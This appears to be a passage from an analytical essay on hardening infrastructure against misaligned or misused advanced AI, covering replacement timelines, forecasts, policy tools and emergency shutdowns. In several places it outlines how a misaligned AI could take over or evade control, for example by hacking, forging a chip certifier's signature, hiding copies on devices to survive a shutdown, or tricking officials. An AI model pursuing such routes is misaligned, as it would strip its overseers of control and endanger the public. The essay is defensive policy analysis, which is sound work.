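The Windows case is a small example of hardening, because Windows 11 officially requires a security chip that many older computers lack. The last figure comes from the US standards agency NIST's security guide for industrial systems, which lists a lifetime of only three to five years for ordinary office computers.

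If owners replace equipment evenly as it wears out, the share they have replaced after *t* years is *t/L*, where *L* is its working life. With a life of 15 years, only 20% of controllers would be new after three years. Replacing 90% in that time would take 4.5 times the usual rate, in plants that often can't stop for long. Owners can avoid some replacements by putting a verified firewall in front of an old controller, but somebody still has to make and install the firewall.

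Speeding up one step has a limited effect on the total time. For example, a secure controller might need three years of design and proof, one year to set up production and six years of installation. If AI made the design and proof fifty times faster, the whole job would take just over seven years instead of ten.

AI should help most with software updates, because they don't need a factory. Anthropic reports that one release by the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expects the number of patches it releases to keep growing. But customers' administrators have to test and install these additional patches.

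AI also makes delays in security updates more dangerous. Browser developers often publish corrected code before the update reaches users, so anyone can compare it with the old code to look for the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is one of the fastest companies at fixing flaws, so slower ones are presumably more exposed.

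The number of organisations that need hardening is another obstacle. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project added about 150 organisations in June to its original 50 or so, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The project's roughly 200 partners are at most 0.2% of that number, although many partners maintain software that others depend on.

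More advanced AI might eventually speed up the factories and the installation, as Buterin hopes. In *My response to AI 2027*, he agrees that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world. But this speedup would arrive at about the same time as the AI the countermeasures are meant to stop.

### When an AI might defeat the defences

Forecasters usually ask when AI will match human researchers or experts. This is only a rough guide to when an AI could defeat a particular set of defences, which they rarely ask about.

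In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two milestones. An AI company has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) roughly when it would rather have its AIs and no human researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. All of them now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

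Lifland and colleagues' biggest piece of evidence is an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this at under 4%, even in their most aggressive model. Their various methods now give dates for SAR between February 2027 and the middle of 2028.

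The same group has revised its forecasts quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date for an earlier milestone, AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he still gave SAR only even odds of arriving before 2029. The latest forecast may be right, but it could easily move again, especially if METR revises its estimate.

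Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects a little more time. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that in October he put AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, two to three years away. That means late 2028 to late 2029. Before the latest evidence, Redwood Research published an estimate of only about a 6% chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027, the date Anthropic had predicted. Buterin wrote in 2025 that if the length of the tasks AIs can do alone kept doubling every seven months, they would be able to do a whole human career's work unaided in the mid-2030s. If METR is right about the recent speed-up, they will probably reach that point sooner.

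Even these later dates leave little time for replacing equipment. If controllers last 15 years, their owners would replace about 13% of them within two years of the end of 2026, 20% within three and 60% within nine. On current forecasts, most industrial equipment will still be old when AI reaches these milestones. Anyone who claims that hardening can replace alignment within a few years has to explain how protection would reach that equipment.

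Weak defences can also fail long before an AI becomes a superhuman researcher. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) simulated network of a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder networks with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by 1 December two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest of these, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

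AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the public versions might have refused. The sudden change in results is more worrying for defenders. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt, while both newer models succeeded in every run they completed. Defenders may therefore get little warning before an AI gets through a defence that has stopped every earlier one.

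### The adaptation buffer

Defenders have some extra time when the people they fear don't yet have the most capable AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) explains why that time is limited. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6m in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 had needed. As the number of developers grows, it becomes harder to control what they all build and release.

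Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to adapt to capabilities that will spread anyway. People can make a harmful use harder, stop it from succeeding, or limit the damage afterwards. For example, a criminal might use AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing secrets. The company could make its staff's contact details harder to find, let only a few employees open its most sensitive files, and keep false documents on its servers to mislead a thief.

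Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time available for hardening the adaptation buffer. It runs from the first appearance of a dangerous AI capability to its wide availability, and it lets defenders see what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner argues that trying to stop such a capability from ever spreading would be ineffective and invasive, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. She compares this to trying to control nuclear weapons if they needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large enough plot of soil.

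According to Toner, developers can give defenders more time by delaying wide access to a new capability, and forecasters can help them start earlier by identifying the capability before it appears. She warns that defenders may still have too little time, particularly if several new threats arrive within a few years.

#### How long the buffer lasted for Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview provides a real case to measure.

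| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since the restricted release |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 partners get access to Mythos Preview | |
| 30 April | GPT-5.5, with similar hacking ability, is already available to the public | At most 23 days |
| 23 October | The best downloadable model scores about as well as the top closed models of 6–7 months earlier | About 6½ months |

The second date comes from Willison (2026), who noted that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos and that people could already use it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network with no active defences. When Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, the first competitor had already reached that level.

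The third date is an estimate from Epoch AI, a research organisation. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on an index of hacking ability. On 23 October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported the result, a lag of six to seven months. Six to seven months earlier was late March to late April, when Mythos Preview appeared. An overall score doesn't show that GLM-5.3 can do everything Mythos Preview could.

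So the buffer was either about three weeks or about half a year, depending on what counts as wide availability. A company that runs its own model can block suspicious requests or withdraw the model. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its new public model in June, within days of release, after a US government directive. But nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, and its users can remove its safeguards. Half a year is therefore probably the better measure for determined attackers.

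Future buffers may be shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that in early December the downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier, though Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. These figures measure general ability, not hacking, but AISI sees hacking ability increasingly emerging as a by-product of general progress.

Half a year wasn't enough to fix most of the flaws Glasswing had found. By early November, only 12% of the open-source flaws it had reported had a known patch. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", when so many other critical flaws came to light that emergency response teams were under strain. Lambert thinks this may be a sign that the system is working, as more people and money go into repairs. A researcher using GPT-5.6 Sol found one of the worst flaws, in the web programming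 language PHP, before attackers did, which supports that view.

#### Why the frontier itself gets no buffer

Two periods add up to a defender's total warning:

*time to prepare = F + L*

*F* is the time between a convincing forecast of a capability and the first AI that has it. *L* is the time from then until the attacker has such an AI. For a criminal who had to wait for a downloadable model with Mythos's abilities, *L* was about half a year. If Mythos Preview had been misaligned, *L* would have been zero, because the model would have been the attacker. It might have acted before 7 April, while only Anthropic was using it and nobody outside the company knew what to prepare for.

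Toner says that her argument concerns people who misuse AI, and that she is much less confident that adaptation will work against machines more capable than humans. The buffer normally lets defenders use this year's best model against attackers who have last year's. But if the best model is the attacker, the AIs that people can still trust are likely to be weaker than it.

Work done during one buffer can still help later. A program verified to protect against criminals stays verified when a misaligned AI arrives, and isolated networks and backups remain useful too. But defenders can't wait to see what the frontier system can do before they harden against it. They have to rely on forecasts, so they have only *F* to prepare.

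### What a six-month lead is worth

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about whether aligned AIs could safely be six months behind a misaligned superintelligence, but they are partly measuring different things. Kokotajlo worries about the gap in ability, which is larger for the same six months when progress is faster. At 1.7 times the historical rate, six months is equivalent to about ten months of ordinary progress. If AI made research ten times as fast, it would be equivalent to five years, and a follower might understand very little of what the leader was planning. Davidson focuses on the years of construction that a takeover would need, and smarter AI speeds up construction much less than research.

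Construction matters most if an AI is to survive without people. If it killed everyone before it had robots to run power stations and make chips, it would soon lose the machines it runs on. An AI that kept people alive and controlled them through hacking, threats or political influence would need much less new infrastructure, so Davidson's argument seems stronger against sudden extinction than against loss of control.

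Slow construction also helps defenders less if they don't recognise the threat. In the race ending of AI 2027, people help to build the robot factories because they trust the AI, so most of the delay passes before anybody starts to resist. Defenders also need time to build. If a robot army takes four years to build and putting air filters and sensors in most buildings takes six, the delay favours the attacker. A follower six months behind the leader could be close enough, but only if it is aligned, suspects the leader early and already has physical defences under way.

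In 2026, OpenAI's public model matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability within 23 days, well under the three-month lag that would make Kokotajlo more optimistic. But he wants competitors to stay that close while AI is rapidly improving itself, when a short lag could become a large gap in ability.

### Whether people build defences before a disaster

Yudkowsky doubts that defenders will use whatever time they have. Replying to Kokotajlo, he wrote that even after Covid-19 people didn't shut down gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in defences against the next threat. An American executive order did halt federal funding for some of this research, but only in May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began. People still disagree about whether such research caused the pandemic.

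Cockpit doors are a clearer case in his favour. Hijackers took over more than a hundred American aircraft between 1968 and 1972, so the danger was well known. Yet airlines fitted reinforced doors only after the attacks of September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people. Installing them then took 19 months, which suggests that a lack of motivation had been a bigger obstacle than engineering.

The year 2000 software repairs, by contrast, were made before the failures they were meant to prevent. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year and would have confused 2000 with 1900. Programmers had warned of this for years, and companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong. Some countries that did less work also had few failures, so part of the spending may have been unnecessary, but people clearly can repair software around the world before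 a disaster.

They had several advantages, though. Everybody knew the deadline to the second, and a company could test its programs by setting a test computer's clock forward. A bank that ignored the problem would mainly have harmed itself. And they were fixing a software flaw, which couldn't search for the programs they had missed. Defenders against misaligned AI have a deadline that moves by a year between forecasts, no equivalent test, and an opponent that might look for the weaknesses they haven't fixed.

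Project Glasswing falls somewhere between these cases. Anthropic and its partners began before any known catastrophe, so Yudkowsky's pessimism is too strong for software. But they began only after a model could find the flaws. Starting that late can still do a lot of good against criminals, but defences against a misaligned frontier system would have to start earlier.

### What to do first if time is short

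A defence that arrives after the attack is worth nothing, so defenders should consider how likely each project is to finish in time as well as how much it would help:

*value = reduction in the attacker's chance of success × P(the project finishes first)*

For example, better settings and backups might take six months and reduce an AI's chance of success by 10 percentage points, while new controllers might take ten years and reduce it by 40. If the first project has a 90% chance of finishing in time and the second has a 10% chance, the expected reductions are 9 and 4 points. With longer timelines, those chances might rise to 98% and 50%, and the expected reductions to about 10 and 20 points. Buterin wants to slow down superintelligence partly for this reason. He thinks it would be less dangerous if it arrived in ten years rather than three, and even less so in thirty.

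Under short timelines, the AI companies' own computers are probably the most urgent place to secure. A new frontier system starts there, so restrictions on what it can reach have to be ready before the system is. There are also few such sites compared with the number of power stations or home routers. Better security would also make theft harder. Lifland and colleagues warn that China could probably steal the method for training a SAR, and maybe the model itself.

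Defenders can begin with measures that need no new equipment. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, multi-factor login and detailed logs because they improve security without depending on any particular patch. Owners can also disconnect machines that don't need a network, reduce AI agents' permissions, and practise restoring systems from offline backups. Bernardi and colleagues list repair plans and spare infrastructure among their remedies for cyberattacks, and these would help even if an AI used a method nobody had predicted.

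People should also use today's AI to fix the few pieces of software that almost everything depends on, such as operating-system kernels, login programs and the systems that deliver updates. Fixing one of these protects far more machines than fixing an ordinary application. It makes sense to do this soon, because people can still check much of what current models produce, and later models may be better at hiding sabotage.

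Slow physical projects should come next, starting where a single failure could be catastrophic and there isn't much equipment to replace. Machines that make DNA fit that description better than household devices do. Most of these projects won't finish by 2028, but they should still get some money now, because the forecasts of short timelines may be wrong and waiting until they have failed would delay a ten-year project by several years.

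## What hardening needs from governments and AI companies

Many of the quickest defences, such as backups, patches and tighter permissions, need no new technology. Organisations still neglect them, partly because whoever pays for a defence usually gets only a small share of the benefit.

### Why the owner of a weak system spends too little

Suppose a software supplier could spend £1m a year to cut its annual chance of a serious breach by one percentage point. A breach would cost the supplier £20m, and its customers and the people who depend on them another £500m. The spending would prevent an average of £5.2m in losses a year, but only £200,000 of that would be the supplier's own, so a supplier that cares only about profit won't spend the money.

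The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) gives the same explanation for why society underinvests in resilience, and adds that AI developers bear only part of the potential harm from the risks they create. Spending on resilience is small by the industry's standards. The UK AI Security Institute's grants for protecting societal systems total at most £4m, while private investors put $33.9bn into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25bn, but AI resilience is only one of the causes that money covers.

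Hardening will take more than research. The latest Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It points out that researchers had known for years how to prevent some of the past year's prominent AI incidents, but market incentives weren't enough to make companies do it.

### Standards, liability, public money and procurement

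Governments have four main ways to change those incentives, and all four have already been tried on ordinary software.

| Instrument | Example | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | The EU's Cyber Resilience Act bans the sale of digital products with known exploitable flaws and requires security updates | Makers have had to report flaws under active attack since September 2026, but the main requirements start in December 2027 |
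| Liability | The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective software, even if they weren't negligent | It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Public funding | Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays people to maintain important open-source software | It has invested more than €20m since the programme began in 2022 |
| Procurement | A US rule required companies selling software to federal agencies to attest that they had developed it securely | The White House withdrew the rule in January 2026 and let each agency set its own requirements |

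Liability gives the supplier a stronger financial reason to prevent breaches. If the supplier had to pay a fifth of other people's losses, a breach would cost it £120m instead of £20m. Cutting the chance of a breach by one percentage point would then save it £1.2m a year, more than the £1m it would have to spend. The EU directive also stops a manufacturer from reducing what it owes by blaming the hacker who exploited the flaw. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so a hospital that loses its records would have to rely on its contract or other laws.

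Liability works much less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a breach did £1 trillion of damage and the supplier was worth £2bn, the victims could recover at most 0.2% of their losses. They also might not survive to sue. Standards avoid both problems because inspectors can enforce them before anything goes wrong.

In *d/acc*, Buterin considers liability for the users of AI, the companies that offer it and the developers who build it. He also suggests making people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give the owners of servers and laboratories a reason to secure them. Such a rule seems harsh on a small clinic that can only buy what its suppliers sell, though insurers might help by charging less to cover equipment that meets a good standard.

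Neither EU law does much about the two slowest parts of hardening. The Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements won't apply to equipment already on the market before December 2027 unless somebody substantially modifies it, so a factory can keep its old controllers. Both laws also largely exempt open-source software developed outside any business. The exemption is sensible, since volunteers might stop if they faced fines, but it means funding is the only way to help the maintainers who are struggling with Glasswing's reports. Germany's €20m is a useful start, but it has to cover several years and dozens of projects.

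Procurement can work faster than legislation because a government can refuse to buy from careless suppliers. Governments can also attach conditions to research funding. The US AI Action Plan, for example, requires federally funded researchers to order DNA only from suppliers that screen for dangerous sequences (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, *Position*, 2026). A terrorist with private money could still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. A new administration can also undo such conditions without passing a law, as happened with the withdrawn software rule.

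### Chips that refuse uncertified code

Tegmark and Omohundro want a far more demanding standard, under which all powerful chips would run only programs that come with a proof of safety. A few careful countries couldn't achieve this alone, because developers could move to wherever unrestricted chips were available.

The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and a few other governments could probably impose a rule on most new AI chips, because TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can supply. But China is building its own chip industry, so it would also have to agree. Governments would also need to find the millions of AI chips already in use and get their owners to replace them or accept inspections.

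Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes how countries could enforce a milder agreement through chip tracking, monitoring of data centres and rights to audit them. The Singapore Consensus adds that security features in the chips could let countries check each other's compliance without seeing trade secrets. But engineers still have to make these features efficient and build them into real data centres.

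Whoever wrote the certification rules would decide which programs the world's most powerful computers could run. They could use that authority to shut out a competitor or to ban software that protects dissidents from surveillance. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten raised a similar worry about a plan to limit the pace of AI, asking what would stop the people who set the limit from keeping AI scarce to enrich themselves.

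The certifier would also be an obvious target for a misaligned AI. An AI that forged the certifier's signature, or persuaded it to approve a bad rule, could run its own code everywhere and stop everyone else's. Dividing the authority among countries would help. If changes needed signatures from five of seven countries, no single country could abuse the system. But any three could block an urgent correction, perhaps to win an unrelated concession.

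The full version looks unrealistic for the next few years. Nobody can prove that a leading neural network is safe, and ARIA has stopped relying on timely international agreement about gatekeepers, even though that would have required less of governments than the full version. Chips that only report their location and how heavily they are used would be much easier to agree on. They could help verify a treaty, but would do little to stop harmful code.

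### Protecting targets or policing attackers

The dispute over chips is part of an older one about whether to make targets harder to attack or to stop people from attacking them. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far we have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's examples include the easily made nuclear bomb that Dynomight uses as a comparison.

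Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is a condition in which governments can't reliably prevent individuals from doing something forbidden, the world can't reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that somebody would use almost any weapon. Two ways to leave it are extremely effective preventive policing and effective global governance. In his most extreme illustration, everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers step in when someone appears to be building a weapon. Bostrom discusses the dangers of such a system at length and doesn't claim to know that the world is this vulnerable.

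In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin objects to the common view that universal surveillance by a dominant power is the only solution. He gives two reasons to strengthen the defenses of potential victims ("armor the sheep") instead of trying to hunt down every attacker. First, no single power rules the world, and a country that tried to watch everyone would frighten its rivals into arming themselves. Second, a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack.

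Kokotajlo wrote that this might be the only one of Buterin's policy conclusions he disagreed with. He would decide case by case, since societies deal with murder by catching murderers.

The murder analogy supports policing less than it seems to. More than 400,000 people are murdered every year, and societies survive because each murder kills few people and the police can arrest the killer afterwards. Nobody could arrest a superintelligence after a successful takeover. Policing would have to prevent every attempt, which again raises Bostrom's problem of how much surveillance would be needed. Societies also don't rely on policing alone when a single successful crime would be disastrous. For example, they guard nuclear weapons and also investigate people who might steal them.

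Whether policing or protecting the targets is better probably depends on how many people inspectors would have to watch. Training a frontier model takes a very large data centre, and inspectors could plausibly watch all of those without looking inside anyone's home. If a dangerous model can run on equipment that millions of people own, inspectors would have to watch all of those people, and protecting the targets looks much more attractive. So policing can work at the frontier for a while, but it gets harder and more intrusive as the same capability spreads.

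Kokotajlo would prefer to police AGI through international coordination, which he thinks could work even though he expects offence to beat defence. He compares it to the UN Security Council, which has a lot of authority but isn't a single dangerous ruler. Noah Weinberger, then a political science student, replied that five countries can each veto the Council's decisions, so a binding treaty is a long way off. This is a good objection to working through the Council, but the United States and China could make an agreement without it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons.

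### Whether spreading AI helps the defence

Buterin wants AI capabilities to spread because he thinks that if one actor gets very far ahead and its AI is misaligned, nobody else can resist it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, make it harder for one company to get that far ahead. He therefore considers hostility to open models increasingly risky, and Kokotajlo agrees. But Buterin doesn't think that publishing openly justifies speeding up frontier AI development.

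The main argument on the other side is that nobody can recall an open model or see what people do with it. According to the Singapore Consensus, open models are about 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. Goemans and colleagues point out that a weaker model can sometimes match a stronger one by using more computing power on a problem. Withholding only the best model may therefore delay attackers by less than that gap.

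Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to develop more like an ordinary technology, say the conflict is inescapable. In a passage that another Astral Codex Ten reader quotes, they argue that restricting AI might help contain a superintelligence but would concentrate the market in fewer companies. They say open models would make society more resilient to ordinary misuse but could lead to a superintelligence that nobody controls. They worry more about misuse and concentrated power, so they lean towards openness.

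Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, suggest a compromise in which developers release a model more openly the safer they can show it to be. They admit that no common standard exists, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Bengio and colleagues add that small increases in risk can accumulate. Ten releases might each look acceptable because they raise the risk by only 10%, but together they would make it about 2.6 times as high.

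Buterin is right that a large gap is dangerous, but open models may not close it. Even a six-month lag could be too long once the frontier system is rapidly improving itself, and an open model gives criminals new abilities immediately. A better argument for open models is that defenders can use them to check their own software without anyone's permission.

#### Who gets early access

Restricted access is a middle course that lets defenders use a dangerous capability before it becomes public. Project Glasswing is the main example. Few of its first partners supplied power, water, healthcare or communications, although a misaligned AI would probably target these services. The partners that Anthropic added in June helped fill this gap. They came from more than 15 countries, but over 150 countries probably still had no partner of their own.

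Anthropic chose Glasswing partners whose software many others rely on, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is sensible when access is scarce. A clinic in a country with no partners still benefits if Glasswing fixes its operating system. But the project won't find the bad password on the clinic's own server or the flaws in software that only one region uses. Small organisations like the clinic may not get access until attackers have similar tools.

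Defenders could wait a long time for the most capable models to be safe enough for general release. In June, Anthropic said that it didn't have good enough safeguards to release models with abilities like Mythos Preview's to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that did. It planned to give many more organisations access for specific defensive work after verifying their identities. Governments could also ask AI companies to offer defenders early access at a discount, which is one of the options Bengio and colleagues describe.

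Even the organisations on the list can't count on keeping their access, as the US export-control directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed in June. If a country's water companies depend on an American model for their security, the US government can cut off their access. A somewhat weaker open model would be a useful backup.

### How slowing AI and hardening support each other

Slowing AI would give defenders more time and keep the attacker weaker in the meantime. Buterin thinks the least intrusive and most robust way to do it is probably a treaty on the most advanced hardware. Tamper-resistant chips, which are useful for defence, would also help countries check that others are keeping to the treaty.

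His main worry about a treaty is that armed forces will demand an exemption. He sees military and related organisations as the main source of risk, so a treaty that exempted them could make matters worse. Civilian companies would slow down, and the most dangerous work would continue in secret.

In *d/acc*, Buterin also proposes a "soft pause" for emergencies. Industrial AI hardware would need new signatures from several international bodies every week to keep running. If those bodies withheld their signatures, the world would lose 90–99% of its computing power for a year or two. With that little computing power, a three-month training run would take between 2.5 and 25 years. Bitcoinist quotes him as saying that he would choose this only if he were convinced that liability rules weren't enough.

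The same signatures would work for every device, so the international bodies couldn't switch off one country's machines and leave another's running. This limits the keyholders' power, which is a clear advantage over a system that certifies each program, but it also prevents them from making an exception for defenders. AI now finds many of the flaws and writes many of the proofs, so a pause would slow defensive work too. Governments would do better to finish the most important software repairs beforehand and use the pause for jobs that depend mainly on people, such as replacing equipment.

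One critic called the soft pause naive without military enforcement. According to Coinlive, Buterin agreed that the task would be daunting but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult. That is true, but it doesn't address enforcement. A country that expected to win the race could build chips that run without the signatures, so other countries would need a way to detect this and a threat serious enough to deter it.

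#### Plan A

*AI 2040* sets out "Plan A", a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends but doesn't predict, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the agreement as an arms control deal. Both countries can take the time to become confident that their systems are safe, because neither has to fear that the other is cutting corners on safety.

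Those ten years would give owners time to replace most of today's industrial controllers. At the usual rate, they will have replaced only 20% by the start of 2030, but about 87% by the start of 2040. The new controllers will be safer only if somebody requires it, so the delay makes standards like the Cyber Resilience Act more valuable.

Hardening would in turn help a deal to slow AI development. A government will be reluctant to slow its own AI companies if spies can steal their models and hand them to a rival that hasn't slowed down. Bengio and colleagues report that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Some security improvements could come quickly, but securing the hardware supply would probably take years. The inspection equipment also needs protection, since a country could cheat by hacking the sensors that count its chips.

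80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises Plan A as a verified deal to slow down, be radically transparent and spread AI broadly. Many companies and countries would get close to the frontier. That would make it less likely that one of them dominates the rest, but more of them could misuse AI or make a serious mistake. Hardening is therefore at least as necessary under Plan A as in a race.

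A deal like this faces a large political obstacle. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) think the agreement they propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but they admit that the political will doesn't exist and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective. In the meantime, governments can fund the parts that are useful either way. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes resilience and technology for verifying agreements among measures that would cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks are unlikely.

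### Why successful alignment would not be enough

Some people who get powerful AI will want to do harm with it, and an AI that does what its user intends would help them. Developers can train a model to refuse, but people can remove that training from an open model. A dictator or a criminal group might also train its own model.

Suppose 50,000 groups have an AI capable of helping with a catastrophic attack, and one group in 10,000 wants to carry one out. Even if every AI is perfectly obedient, there will be about five attempts. If each has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. Hardening that cuts the chance of success to 1% per attempt would reduce this to about 5%. More alignment research wouldn't help in this example, because the AIs are already doing what their users want.

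The first group with an aligned superintelligence could avoid this by stopping everyone else from getting one. Buterin considers that dangerous, because everyone's survival would then depend on one AI staying aligned and on the people who control it. Anyone who prefers a world with many powerful actors therefore has a reason to support hardening, even if they are optimistic about alignment.

The Singapore Consensus partly reflects this reasoning. The 2025 version had three areas of research: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. The 2026 version adds societal resilience as a fourth, because growing misuse and malfunctions have shown that prevention isn't enough. It also warns that society gets few chances to practise for severe disruptions, so defenders should learn as much as they can from the current wave of cyberattacks. It endorses hardening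 as a second layer and still calls for research on alignment and control.

### Whether society could survive its own emergency measures

If prevention fails, people may have to shut down the infrastructure that a rogue AI runs on. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the possible responses into three classes. The mildest responses affect at most one data centre. The next class includes cutting networks and closing whole groups of data centres. The most drastic responses shut down power and industrial production across wide areas, and would probably affect billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care.

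Gruetzemacher therefore wants two kinds of resilience. The first keeps it physically possible for people to regain control. For example, robots could have hardware that stops them working unless people regularly send a cryptographic authorisation. Power stations could have emergency switches that no one can override over a network, and restarting a station could require two people on site. The second kind makes the shutdown survivable, through reserves of food, medicine and power.

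The second kind affects whether leaders would dare to act. Suppose a takeover would kill all 8 billion people, and a shutdown would certainly prevent it but would kill 400 million. Leaders who want to minimise expected deaths should order the shutdown only if they think the chance of a takeover is above

*400 million / 8 billion = 5%.*

If reserves cut the deaths from a shutdown to 40 million, the threshold for ordering one falls to 0.5%. Governments could then act on much weaker evidence, and therefore earlier. A rogue AI would also have more reason to believe that they would go through with a shutdown, which might deter it.

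Gruetzemacher thinks resilience is much easier politically than slowing AI. This seems right for food reserves, which are useful in any disaster. It is less convincing for the robots, because nearly every manufacturer would have to include the check, and their governments would have to agree on who issues the authorisations. Certified chips face much the same problem. Emergency switches can also be misused. An AI that can't disable a country's switches might trick officials into using them, and a false alarm could do as much damage as an attack.

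Shutting down infrastructure may not eliminate a misaligned AI either, because the AI could hide copies of itself on people's devices and restart when the power returns. Gruetzemacher points out that the most reliable remedy is to keep some restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected equipment, but doubts that people would accept this.

No country seems ready for the most drastic shutdown. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher says no state has acted on their findings. It is also unclear whether the United States has plans that would still work if it lost critical infrastructure nationwide.
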